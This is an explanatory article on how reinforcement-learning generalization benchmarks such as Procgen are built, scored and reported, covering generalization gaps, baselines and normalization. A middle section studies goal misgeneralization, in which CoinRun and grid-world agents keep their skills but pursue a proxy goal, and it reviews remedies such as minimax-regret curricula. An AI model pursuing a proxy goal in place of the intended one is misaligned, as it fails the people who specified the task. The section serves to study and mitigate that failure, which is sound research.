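# Baselines and Reporting in Generalization Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning

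## What procedurally generated benchmarks measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more reward. A generalization benchmark is a standard test of whether what an agent learned in some situations carries over to new ones. In a procedurally generated benchmark, a program creates these situations, usually levels of a simple game, so researchers can have as many as they want and hold some back for the test. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) catalogued 55 test environments, 21 of which use procedural generation. The running example here is Procgen, a suite of 16 games that the AI company OpenAI released in December 2019.

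At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation (in Procgen, a 64 by 64 pixel colour image) and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation. Most policies in this field are probabilistic, meaning they assign a probability to each available action, so the agent may act differently when it receives the same observation twice. An episode is one play of the game, from the start until the agent succeeds, dies or runs out of time. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, and training searches for a policy with a high average return.

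For years researchers mostly measured an agent's return on the same game and the same levels it had trained on. The standard testbed, a collection of old Atari games called the Arcade Learning Environment, had no separate test set, although such sets were standard in other branches of machine learning. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, showed that a high score on the training level can hide a failure to play other levels of the same game. They trained agents on a single hand-made level of a dungeon game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. On that level the agents averaged 6.97 points out of a possible 8. On four other hand-made levels they averaged −0.45, −0.53, 0.07 and −0.58, and on three of those four an agent acting at random did better.

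### From a seed to a level

The remedy is a generator that builds each level from an integer seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. In CoinRun, which later became the first Procgen game, the agent starts at the far left of a side-scrolling level and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. In between are saws, chasms and enemies that pace back and forth, all of which are fatal to touch. The seed determines the number and type of platform sections, where the crates and obstacles go, and what artwork they use.

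A set of levels is then just a list of seeds. The project page for OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* gives two settings that define the set, the lowest seed and the number of levels to generate from there. Setting them to 0 and 200 gives the agent the levels with seeds 0 to 199, repeatedly and in random order. Setting the number of levels to 0 removes the limit, so the agent will almost never see the same level twice.

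The test is zero-shot, meaning that the agent gets no practice on the held-out levels and its weights stay frozen. An earlier benchmark built on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, however, allowed agents a million steps of further training on the test levels, so it measures how fast an agent adapts rather than how well it plays without that training.

Kirk and colleagues put the quantity of interest into a formula. They treat a game as a family of decision problems, one for each seed *c*, and a benchmark as a choice of two probability distributions over seeds, one for training and one for testing. The score to maximize is

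J(π) = E<sub>c ~ p_test</sub> [ expected return of policy π on level *c* ]

or in words, the policy's average return over levels drawn from the test distribution. During training the agent sees only levels from the training distribution, which on Procgen is uniform over a short fixed list of seeds. Nobody can compute J exactly when the generator has billions of seeds, so researchers estimate it by playing a number of episodes and taking the mean.

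Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) made the first large measurement of this kind, on CoinRun, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and each point on the resulting curves is an average over 10,000 episodes. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did far better on those levels than on new ones, and the difference was still noticeable at 16,000. CoinRun is an easy game that requires little more than running right and timing jumps, so the researchers were surprised that an agent could see thousands of levels and still partly memorize them.

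### The Procgen protocol

Procgen was created because one game is a narrow basis for conclusions about learning in general. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) added 15 games to CoinRun, including mazes, shooters, a game in which a fish must eat smaller fish, and a heist in which the player must find coloured keys for coloured locks. All 16 games share the same image format and the same 15 actions, each a combination of buttons, so one agent design can train on any of them without changes. In some games, several of the actions do nothing.

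Each game comes in a hard and an easy mode, and each mode has its own recommended protocol:

| | Hard mode | Easy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 500 | 200 |
| Training steps | 200 million | 25 million |
| Computing cost per game and run | about 24 GPU-hours | about 3 GPU-hours |
| Test | zero-shot, on the full distribution of levels | zero-shot, on the full distribution of levels |

The mode describes the whole distribution of levels, but individual levels within either mode vary a lot in difficulty, and a few are broken. Cobbe and colleagues believed that more than 99% of levels in every game could be solved, but OpenAI's project page lists a fault in Jumper that ends about 7% of levels after one action, whatever the agent does. OpenAI chose not to fix it so that new results would stay comparable with published ones.

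A run is one complete training of an agent from a fresh random start. For a single method with a single configuration, three runs on each of the 16 games take roughly 1,150 GPU-hours in hard mode and 144 in easy mode. These compute requirements are much of the reason university groups have mostly chosen easy mode and the number of runs tends to stay small.

The agents in the Procgen paper learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO is still the usual comparison method on these benchmarks. It plays the game with the current policy to collect a batch of experience, makes several rounds of small updates to the policy on that batch, and then repeats. Its objective removes any benefit from moving an action's probability beyond a set margin, typically 20%, from its value when the batch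 was collected, which keeps any one update from ruining what the agent has learned.

Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels based on an experiment in which they trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in every game and tested them on new ones. In almost all games, the agents overfitted badly to the small sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test returns. OpenAI's announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), reports that agents begin to generalize only at 500 to 1,000 levels. A training set of 500 is therefore near the bottom of the useful range, where agents have started to generalize but a better method can still do much better. With 10,000 levels, most methods would do well, and the benchmark would be much worse at distinguishing between them.

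In many games in the same experiment, enlarging the training set past a certain size also raised the return on the training levels. In ordinary supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the training set grows, because more examples are harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the effect to an implicit curriculum, in which a larger set contains more levels of every difficulty and the agent uses what it learns on easy levels to solve harder ones. They offer this as an interpretation and did not test it separately. If this is right, a low training return can result from having too few levels, and training and test returns are less independent than one might assume from seeing them in separate columns of a table.

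### Training on an unchanging order of levels

An ordinary Procgen episode consists of one level, drawn at random. In the Procgen paper's most striking experiment, Cobbe and colleagues fixed the order of the levels instead. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent advanced through the same sequence until it failed, which ended the episode. Atari games work roughly this way, always starting on the same screen. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level in any game. The researchers trained four runs per game, using easy mode to give the agents a fair chance.

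In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their training returns rose as expected. Cobbe and colleagues then replaced the original order of levels with a random sequence, keeping the rules, artwork and difficulty setting the same. Returns collapsed, and the researchers concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

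This result leaves little doubt that a training curve can rise even when the agent is almost entirely memorizing levels, which is enough to make held-out levels necessary. Stronger conclusions call for some care. An agent that never gets past the twentieth level has trained on at most twenty levels, far fewer than the 100 in the other experiment's smallest set, so the result cannot separate the effect of a fixed order from the effect of having very few levels.

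The scoring also exaggerates the difference. Because a failure ends the episode, an agent that solves each new level with probability *p* clears *p*/(1 − *p*) levels per episode on average, which is 9 levels when *p* is 0.9 and only 1 when *p* is 0.5. A moderate loss of skill per level therefore causes a very large loss of return. The agents still generalize poorly, but the size of the drop should not be compared with differences from ordinary one-level episodes. The experiment shows that the Atari setup *could* reward memorization on this scale, which is a good reason to distrust that setup, but it included no Atari games and so did not measure how much memorization they reward.

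### What a held-out score covers

A good return on held-out levels is evidence of skill at new levels from the same generator, but that skill may not extend to other levels. Justesen and colleagues trained agents on generated dungeon levels, with a new level in every episode. After 100 million steps, the agents averaged 4.38 on new levels from the same generator at the same difficulty, where the maximum score was 6.87. On five human-designed levels, with maximum scores of 8 to 10, their averages ranged from −0.29 to 2.49. The generated levels evidently lacked something that the human-designed ones had, and training on more seeds would not have supplied it.

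Kirk and colleagues raise a related objection to benchmarks that, like Procgen, are procedurally generated throughout. Changing the seed changes the layout, colours, enemies and timing all at once, so researchers control little beyond the number of training levels. If an agent fails on a new level, they can't tell from the score whether the cause was an unfamiliar background or an unfamiliar maze. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that combine random generation with factors a researcher can set directly. That seems right for studying why agents fail, but full procedural generation is enough for ranking methods by how well they cope with variety in general, which is what people mostly use Procgen for.

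### From episodes to a published number

Rewards differ from game to game, so raw returns cannot simply be averaged. Cobbe and colleagues rescale them first:

normalized return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Here R is the agent's mean return on a game, and R_min and R_max are constants fixed for that game, which map to 0 and 1. In CoinRun the constants are 5 and 10, and reaching the coin gives a reward of 10. An agent that reaches the coin in three quarters of its episodes has a mean return of 7.5 and a normalized return of (7.5 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.5. In hard-mode StarPilot, a shooter with constants of 1.5 and 35, a normalized return of 0.5 requires a raw return of 18.25. One extra point of raw return adds 0.2 to the normalized return in CoinRun and about 0.03 in StarPilot. Both constants are choices, and changing them would change the normalized return for the same play.

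Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that a ProcGen score means little until the reader knows which policy produced it, at what point in training, and what it is being compared with. Recent papers that all train on 200 levels of each game also differ on something more basic, which levels they use for scoring. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) tests on an endless stream of levels from seed 200 upwards, and *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests on the whole easy distribution, including the training levels. Keshari uses 100 fixed levels starting at seed 1000. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports returns on the 200 training levels themselves, with one episode per level and the agent always taking its most probable action.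 That is a legitimate measure of how well an agent has learned its training set, but it should not be compared directly with the other three results.

Cobbe and colleagues had to settle all such matters in 2020, and their decisions make a fair inventory of what can move a result:

- **Reference scores.** R_min came from a policy that could not see the screen, and R_max in most games from the largest reward on offer.
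- **Test-time rules.** Keshari found that the released code draws each test action from the policy's probabilities, and averages over test episodes played while training is still going on.
- **Comparison methods.** PPO's rival was Rainbow, an algorithm from a different family, which learned next to nothing with its default settings and improved greatly once the researchers had adapted it.
- **Levels and runs sampled.** The main generalization result rests on three runs per game, and the training code that OpenAI published gives every run the same 500 levels unless the user asks for others.
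- **Summary number.** The single score for the suite is the mean of the normalized returns over the 16 games. Cobbe and colleagues preferred it to the median because they had designed the games to be similarly difficult and saw no need for protection against outliers.

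## The generalization gap and the choice of test levels

Many papers on these benchmarks report the generalization gap alongside the held-out return. The gap is the mean return on training levels minus the mean return on held-out levels, so an agent that averages 9 on training levels and 6 on held-out levels has a gap of 3. The gap is an estimate of how much of the agent's performance depends on having trained on those levels, and people often take a smaller gap to mean better generalization.

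Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, divided the gap by the training return:

relative gap = (R_train − R_test) / R_train

A ratio suited their experiment because the agents trained on different kinds of reward. Some received the ordinary game reward, and others were rewarded for visiting as many different parts of the level as possible. After training on 200 levels of Maze, the ordinary agents had a relative gap of 38.8% and the exploring agents one of 1.7%. The small gap would have been hard to interpret without evidence that the exploring agents were good at exploring, so the researchers checked this too. In Maze, these agents reached over 90% of the score of a hand-written wall-following strategy.

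### Small gaps and weak agents

Suppose agent A averages 9 on training levels and 6 on held-out ones, while agent B averages 5 and 4.5. B has the smaller gap, both absolute and relative, but it has learned less and scores lower on new levels. The table lists these invented agents alongside real ones that Zisselman and colleagues tested on two Procgen games. LEEP, an earlier method, trains several policies on different subsets of the levels and in effect acts at random when they disagree.

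| | Training return | Held-out return | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (invented) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 33% |
| Agent B (invented) | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| PPO, Miner | 11.3 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 31% |
| LEEP, Miner | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 42% |
| PPO, BossFight | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 8% |
| LEEP, BossFight | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −67% |

LEEP has hardly learned to play Miner. Its absolute gap there is less than a quarter of PPO's, but its relative gap is larger, so the two measures rank the agents differently. In BossFight, LEEP has the smaller gap on both measures, although its returns are no better than the 0.5 that Procgen's normalization counts as zero. Kirk and colleagues expect even a policy that acts at random to have a gap of about 0. A gap therefore means little unless the reader knows how far the training and test returns are above those of a random policy.

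The problem also affects methods that people might seriously propose. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, compared several rules for choosing which of the 200 training levels an agent should play next, with five runs on each Procgen game. They started from a theorem that limits the gap:

gap ≤ √(2D² × I / n)

Here n is the number of training levels, D is a constant that limits the size of the returns, and I is the mutual information between the policy and the identity of the level, which measures how much the agent's choices reveal about which level it is in. One of the rules favoured levels that were hard to identify from the agent's internal representation, which keeps an estimate of I low. This rule reduced the gap the most but had the worst held-out returns. The result is consistent with the theorem, which limits only the difference between two returns, and even an agent that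 learns nothing has an I and a gap of 0.

Another weakness of the relative gap is that it depends on where the scale starts. In Maze, PPO averages 9.1 on training levels and 5.6 on held-out ones, a relative gap of 38%. Procgen's normalization maps returns of 5 and 10 in this game to 0 and 1, so the averages become 0.82 and 0.12, and the relative gap rises to 85% for the same play. Changing the scale affects the absolute gap only if the unit changes, because subtracting a constant from both returns doesn't change their difference.

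The ratio is meaningless when returns are negative. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on a platform game and then changed only how the game looked. When they changed the background, the average return fell from −118 to −936, which is a gap of −691% under the relative formula. They report the plain difference instead. They also warn that some of the small return gaps in their results occur because the agent fails both before and after the change.

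The gap is still useful in some cases. Kirk and colleagues suggest using it to break ties between methods with similar held-out returns, and when users need assurance that an agent will do about as well in new situations as it did in training. Someone with that need might reasonably prefer agent B. For most purposes, though, Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods by held-out return first. If a paper reports both the training and the held-out return, readers can calculate the gap themselves.

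### Test levels that differ from the training levels

Both forms of the gap assume that the two sets of levels are equally hard. Kirk and colleagues note that a gap of zero does not imply perfect generalization if the test levels are easier. Suppose an agent solves 95% of the easy levels and 70% of the hard levels in a training set with equal numbers of each. It solves 85% of new easy levels and 50% of new hard ones. On a test set with the same mix, its success rate drops from 82.5% to 67.5%, a gap of 15 points. If 90% of the test levels are easy, its test success rate is 81.5% and the gap is only 1 point, even though the agent has memorized just as much.

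The risk that test levels are harder or easier than training levels depends on where the test levels come from. The most common test uses new seeds from the same generator, as Procgen does. Training and test levels then come from one distribution, so they differ in difficulty only by chance. Such a test can reveal memorization, but it is still in-distribution, even when individual levels look unfamiliar.

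Another kind of test shifts a parameter of the generator, such as the size of the maze, the strength of gravity or the colour of the background. Kirk and colleagues distinguish several cases. Suppose an agent trains on levels where either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. Setting both to 0.5 gives a new combination of familiar values, which they call combinatorial interpolation. Setting friction to 0.2 is extrapolation, which is usually harder, and they see no reason to expect standard methods to handle it. Both settings are out-of-distribution because neither occurs in training. A test set that differs only in having a larger share of the low-friction levels from training is also technically out-of-distribution, but the label is not very informative because every test level could have appeared in training.

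In experiments by Cherepanov and colleagues, image filters and similar visual changes reduced the distance agents travelled by 11.7% on average, but the success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.11. Each figure averages the best values that the runs reached at any time in training. The agents could evidently still move through the level. The success rate fell much more sharply than the distance partly because success required a distance of 490, when the best possible run covers about 500. An agent that always stopped at 450 would have a success rate of zero.

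In the remaining kind of test, a feature of the level that always marked the goal during training no longer does. In CoinRun, for example, Cobbe and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, so "go right" and "get the coin" call for the same behaviour. Moving the coin to the middle of the level makes them call for different behaviour. This is an out-of-distribution test if the coin was at the far right in every training level, even though the coin, the platforms and the enemies are all familiar. If a few training levels have a moved coin, training and test again differ in how often a feature appears. It is more useful for a paper to state which features varied in training, how often, and what the test changed than only to call the test out-of-distribution.

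### Curriculum methods and the over-generalization gap

This section has so far assumed a fixed set of training levels. Curriculum methods choose or generate levels to suit the agent's progress, so the levels an agent trains on may differ from the ones its designers started with, and the ordinary generalization gap does not account for this difference.

Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem in small mazes where the agent sees only the tiles next to it. Moss indicated that the goal was near and lava that it was far, so a good agent should explore mossy areas first. They prepared 512 such mazes for training, but the curriculum methods that generate their own levels could also produce mazes without this pattern or with it reversed. Agents trained by these methods did poorly on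 both the original 512 mazes and held-out mazes, so their generalization gap was small. They tended to do well on the kinds of maze their own curriculum had produced.

To measure this, Garcin and colleagues proposed the over-generalization gap:

over-generalization gap = Σ<sub>i</sub> P(i) V(i) − mean of V over the original training levels

V(i) is the agent's expected return on level *i*, and P(i) is the probability that the curriculum picks that level, so the sum is the agent's average return on its own curriculum. For example, an agent might average 0.80 on its curriculum, 0.35 on the original training levels and 0.33 on held-out levels. Its ordinary gap would be only 0.02, but its over-generalization gap would be 0.45. The two add up to 0.47, the full drop from the curriculum to the held-out levels.

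The second term uses the original training levels because the measure should be 0 when the method samples those levels uniformly, since nothing has shifted. If the second term used held-out levels, the measure would equal the ordinary gap in that case.

In the 2024 paper, Garcin and colleagues renamed the measure the shift-induced gap and applied it to Miner, one of three Procgen games in which an adaptive rule that favours certain training levels had not improved on uniform sampling. As they added training levels, the gap shrank under both methods. It shrank under uniform sampling because held-out returns rose, but under the adaptive rule because returns on the training set fell, while returns on the levels the rule favoured kept up with those of uniform sampling. A table that reported only the gap would have shown the same improvement for both methods.

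This evidence is limited because the researchers designed the maze task to highlight the harm of straying from the original levels, and they were proposing a method that avoids it. The over-generalization gap is also informative only if returns are comparable across levels, since a curriculum full of easy levels would produce a large gap even if the agent had learned nothing wrong.

### Goal misgeneralization

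An agent can fail a test because it cannot cope with the new levels, or because it copes well but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) formally defined the second failure, goal misgeneralization, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but earns little reward because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. This proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it in the test. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and implies nothing about what the agent wants.

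The main example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* is CoinRun. Agents trained with the coin in its usual place and were tested with it at random reachable positions. They still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The failure became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. The similarly titled *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found another remedy: agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere.

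Procgen's usual variety did not prevent the failure, because the levels differed in layout, enemies and artwork but not in the one feature that mattered, the position of the coin. Held-out seeds from the same generator would not have exposed the failure, since going right would have earned a high return on those levels too.

It isn't always clear which goal is wrong. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way. This is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training levels were consistent with either goal.

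### The minimax-regret study

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of distinguishing levels in training to test how rare they can be before an agent learns the proxy goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is poor for the true goal. In all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there does not penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy.

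The paper introduces three grid-world games. In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse must reach a piece of cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to collect every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that keeps collecting keys wastes time.

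Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training distribution, with 0% and 100% as reference points, and the test used 256 of them. The researchers compared domain randomization, which draws levels at random from the training distribution, with curriculum methods based on regret. Regret is the best possible expected return on a level minus the agent's expected return. An ideal minimax-regret method trains the agent to minimize its largest regret on any level.

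The theory explains why this should help. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of distinguishing levels. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, or 0.01 when α is 1%. If training stops once the policy is within ε of the best average return, and α is no larger than ε, the proxy policy meets this criterion. This proves that training could stop at a proxy policy, but not that it will.

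Under minimax regret, the rarity of a level does not matter. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level optimally, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret at most ε on every level, including the distinguishing ones, so it is within ε of optimal on any mixture of levels.

Domain randomization learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold, and it was the smallest non-zero share that Langosco and colleagues tried. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in Cheese in the Corner, and some succeeded at lower shares. The strongest was ACCEL, which stores levels with high estimated regret and randomly edits them. It generalized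 well in all three games at every non-zero share, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000, when combined with an oracle that computed the best possible return for each level.

That oracle is a large advantage, because the best possible return can't be calculated for most tasks. The practical alternative is to estimate regret by comparing the agent's current return with its highest return so far on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests, where an agent rarely gets a high return by chance. The methods also need access to distinguishing levels. When the training distribution contained none, ACCEL succeeded only in a variant that could create them by editing other levels.

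ACCEL was also among the methods that did badly in the moss-and-lava mazes. The results are compatible because the two studies trained and tested agents under different conditions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the agent see the whole maze, assumed that the reward was correct in every level, and tested on the levels that a regret-seeking curriculum tends to favour. Garcin and colleagues tested on a narrow family of mazes and gave the agent only a local view, so practice on mazes outside that family could teach it misleading habits. Shifting training towards unusual levels helps if the test includes them but can hurt otherwise.

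### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

A low return on distinguishing levels does not reveal which failure has occurred. A mouse that walks straight to the empty corner and a mouse that gets stuck behind a wall both miss the cheese and score 0. The simplest extra measurement is to score the same episodes again with the proxy's reward, here 1 for reaching the corner:

| Behaviour when the cheese is elsewhere | True return | Proxy return |
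|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | high | usually low |
| Goes to the corner | low | high |
| Gets stuck | low | low |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made this check. Where domain randomization failed, the agents trained with it had a high true return on ordinary levels and a high proxy return on distinguishing levels, so lack of skill did not explain the failure.

Langosco and colleagues counted how often agents died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and how often agents missed the coin but still reached the end of the level when the coin had been moved. The two rates come from different sets of episodes, so they should not be added.

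An agent can earn a fairly high return while pursuing the wrong goal, because it sometimes runs into the coin while moving right. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A hand-written policy that ignored the screen and chose at random between moving right and two diagonal variants collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's 3.63-point advantage could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. The researchers also saw the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

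All these checks require someone to guess the proxy first. If the guess is wrong, an agent that competently pursues some other goal scores low on both returns and looks incompetent. More than one guess may also fit the agent's behavior. The CoinRun agents might have learned to move right or to head for the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to find that moving right was the better explanation.

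## Random and observation-free baselines

In the easy mode of Heist, the Procgen game with coloured keys and locks, a policy that presses buttons at random reaches the gem in about a third of the levels. The gem is worth 10 points, so random play averages a little over 3. In BossFight, a shooter with a maximum score of 13, random play averages less than 0.1. A return of 3 is therefore evidence of learning in BossFight but not in Heist. To interpret a return, readers need a low reference, which is a return that a policy can reach without the skill the benchmark tests.

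### Four low references

Four low references appear in the literature. They differ in whether the policy sees the level and whether it learns anything from the rewards.

| Reference | Sees the level | Learns from rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Random floor | no | no |
| Best constant action | no | only which single action pays best |
| Random-weight network | yes | no |
| Observation-free baseline | no | yes |

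The random floor is the mean return of a policy that gives every action the same probability. Measuring it takes only minutes because it requires no training. The floor depends on how the game's designers listed the actions. Keshari found that Procgen's 15 actions have only five distinct effects in Miner, a game about digging for diamonds. Three actions move the player left and three move it right, but only one moves it up and one down, so a random player mostly moves sideways or stands still. Choosing uniformly among the five effects would probably give a different floor.

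Even a random baseline can be informative. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) compared several small language models with a random walk through simple mazes. The older GPT-4o Mini did systematically worse than the random walk, while the newer models usually did better than random in small mazes.

The best-constant-action baseline is the return from pressing one button throughout, whichever button works best. Researchers should choose the button on the training levels, since picking the best of 15 on the held-out levels would inflate the baseline slightly. On a yes-or-no test, the equivalent is to give the same answer every time. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) asked an AI agent the same question about a corrupted recording and a clean one. The agent's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two, was 0.60, compared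 with the 0.50 it would have scored by always giving the same answer.

A random-weight network does use the observations, but nobody has trained it. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, generated 10,000 small networks for each of several designs, drew every weight from a standard normal distribution, and let each network play 20 episodes. They wanted to measure how hard a task is by how rarely a random network does well at it. In CartPole, a classic exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, more than 3% of the networks without hidden layers scored high enough to count as solving the task. If a share *p* of networks solves a task, the probability that at least one of *N* networks does so is

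1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

If a random network has a probability of *p* = 0.03 of solving CartPole, 100 random guesses will include a solution about 95% of the time, so solving CartPole is very weak evidence that an algorithm learns well. Pendulum is harder to solve by guessing. The best random network scored −635, and a score of about −140 counts as solved.

This method yields a distribution of scores, so a paper that uses it has to state which part serves as the reference. The average network is usually poor, while keeping the best of 10,000 is a crude form of learning. Oller and colleagues tested only five control tasks, each with at most six numbers as input, and left image-based games to future work. Keshari mentions the method as a possible reference for Procgen but did not measure its scores there.

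An observation-free baseline is a policy that trains in the usual way but with its observations masked out. It can learn which actions pay on average, but it cannot adapt to the level in front of it. If it has no memory, it ends up with a single set of action probabilities *q*, which it uses at every step. Uniformly random play and constant actions are both special cases of *q*, so

max<sub>q</sub> J(q) ≥ max( J(uniform), J(best constant action) )

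where J is the mean return. A mixture can also beat both special cases. If the player has to go right and then up to reach an exit, no constant action ever gets there, but a policy that picks at random between "right" and "up" soon does. The inequality holds for the best possible blind policy, and an actual training run may end with a worse one. A blind policy with memory can achieve more, because it can keep track of how many steps have passed and learn a timed sequence of moves.

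### What zero means on Procgen's scale

Cobbe and colleagues wanted to show what score is trivially achievable in each game, so they took R_min, the return that Procgen's normalization maps to 0, from an observation-free baseline. Later papers sometimes describe the constant differently. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein et al., 2025), which proposes an improved image-processing network for Procgen agents, normalizes its results with the 2020 constants but describes R_min as the score of a random agent. This slip affects what readers take a score near 0 to mean, but not the paper's comparisons between networks, because every network gets the same constants.

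CoinRun has the largest discrepancy among the games Keshari measured. R_min is 5 there, so the blind policy collected the 10-point coin in about half of its episodes. That is plausible, since the hand-written policy that Armstrong and colleagues tested, which also ignored the screen, collected more than half of the coins even in levels with moved coins. Uniformly random play does much worse, and Keshari measured a floor of 3.28 on held-out levels. Keshari's own agents averaged 5.72 on those levels, which gives two normalized returns:

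- with the observation-free reference, (5.72 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.14
- with the random floor, (5.72 − 3.28) / (10 − 3.28) = 0.36

Both numbers are correct. The agents have covered 14% of the distance from blind to perfect play, or 36% of the distance from random to perfect play. Confusing the two references can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that averages 4.5 in CoinRun collects the coin in 45% of episodes, compared with about 33% for the random policy, but its normalized return is −0.1. A reader who believes that 0 means random would conclude that it plays worse than chance.

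The choice of reference also changes how large an improvement looks. Two agents with returns of 6 and 8 in CoinRun score 0.20 and 0.60 on the observation-free scale, so a paper could report that the second is three times as good as the first. With the random floor, they score 0.40 and 0.70, and the ratio falls to about 1.7.

Changing the reference never changes which agent is ahead in a single game, but it can change which is ahead in an average over several games, because each game's range determines how much one point of raw return counts. Suppose method X beats method Y by 1 point in CoinRun, and Y beats X by 11 points in StarPilot. StarPilot's easy-mode constants are 2.5 and 64, and its measured floor is 1.67. With the published constants, X's normalized score is 0.200 higher in CoinRun and 0.179 lower in StarPilot, so X has the higher average. With the random floors, it is 0.149 higher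 and 0.176 lower, so Y has the higher average. Such reversals happen only when the averages are close, which is common on this benchmark.

The constants also apply only to the mode in which researchers measured them. In Heist, R_min is 3.5 in easy mode and 2 in hard mode. Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning*, used Procgen's memory mode, which has larger levels and often shows the agent only a small part of them. They trained blind agents in ten runs per game to get new constants, and got 1.2 for Heist.

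Paischer and colleagues also trained two ordinary PPO agents that could see the game, one with memory and one without, on Jumper and Heist. After 25 million steps, both had lower returns than the blind agents. The researchers suggest that irrelevant background details misled the sighted agents and that longer training might have helped. A negative score on Procgen's scale can therefore be correct.

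### How Keshari measured the floor

In a September 2026 study, Keshari examined how to interpret the usual numbers when they are compared with a measured random floor. He trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games in easy mode for 8 million steps, about a third of the recommended 25 million. Each game had six runs, three with the standard image-processing network and three with a variant that combines features at several scales. Keshari also trained agents for 25 million steps on StarPilot, FruitBot and Heist, with 6 to 18 runs per game.

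After training, Keshari froze each agent and had it play 384 episodes on training levels and 384 on held-out levels, in three random draws of levels. The random policy then played the same draws, with the same code and the same way of counting episodes. Its returns provide a separate floor for each of the two returns that make up a generalization gap, whereas Procgen's R_min is one published constant per game. Because the agent and the random policy played the same levels with the same code, easier levels or a different evaluation script cannot explain a difference between their returns.

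Keshari called an agent "above" the floor only if a statistical test found a difference after correcting for testing eight games. The table gives the held-out results at 8 million steps, averaged over the six runs, with actions sampled from the policy's probabilities. The last column uses the 2020 constants, so 0 in that column is the score of an agent that plays without observations.

| Game | Random floor | Agents' return | Above the floor? | Score on the observation-free scale |
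|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | yes | 0.72 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | yes | 0.39 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | yes | 0.26 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | yes | 0.14 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | yes | −0.02 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | unclear | 0.07 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | unclear | 0.05 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | no | −0.10 |

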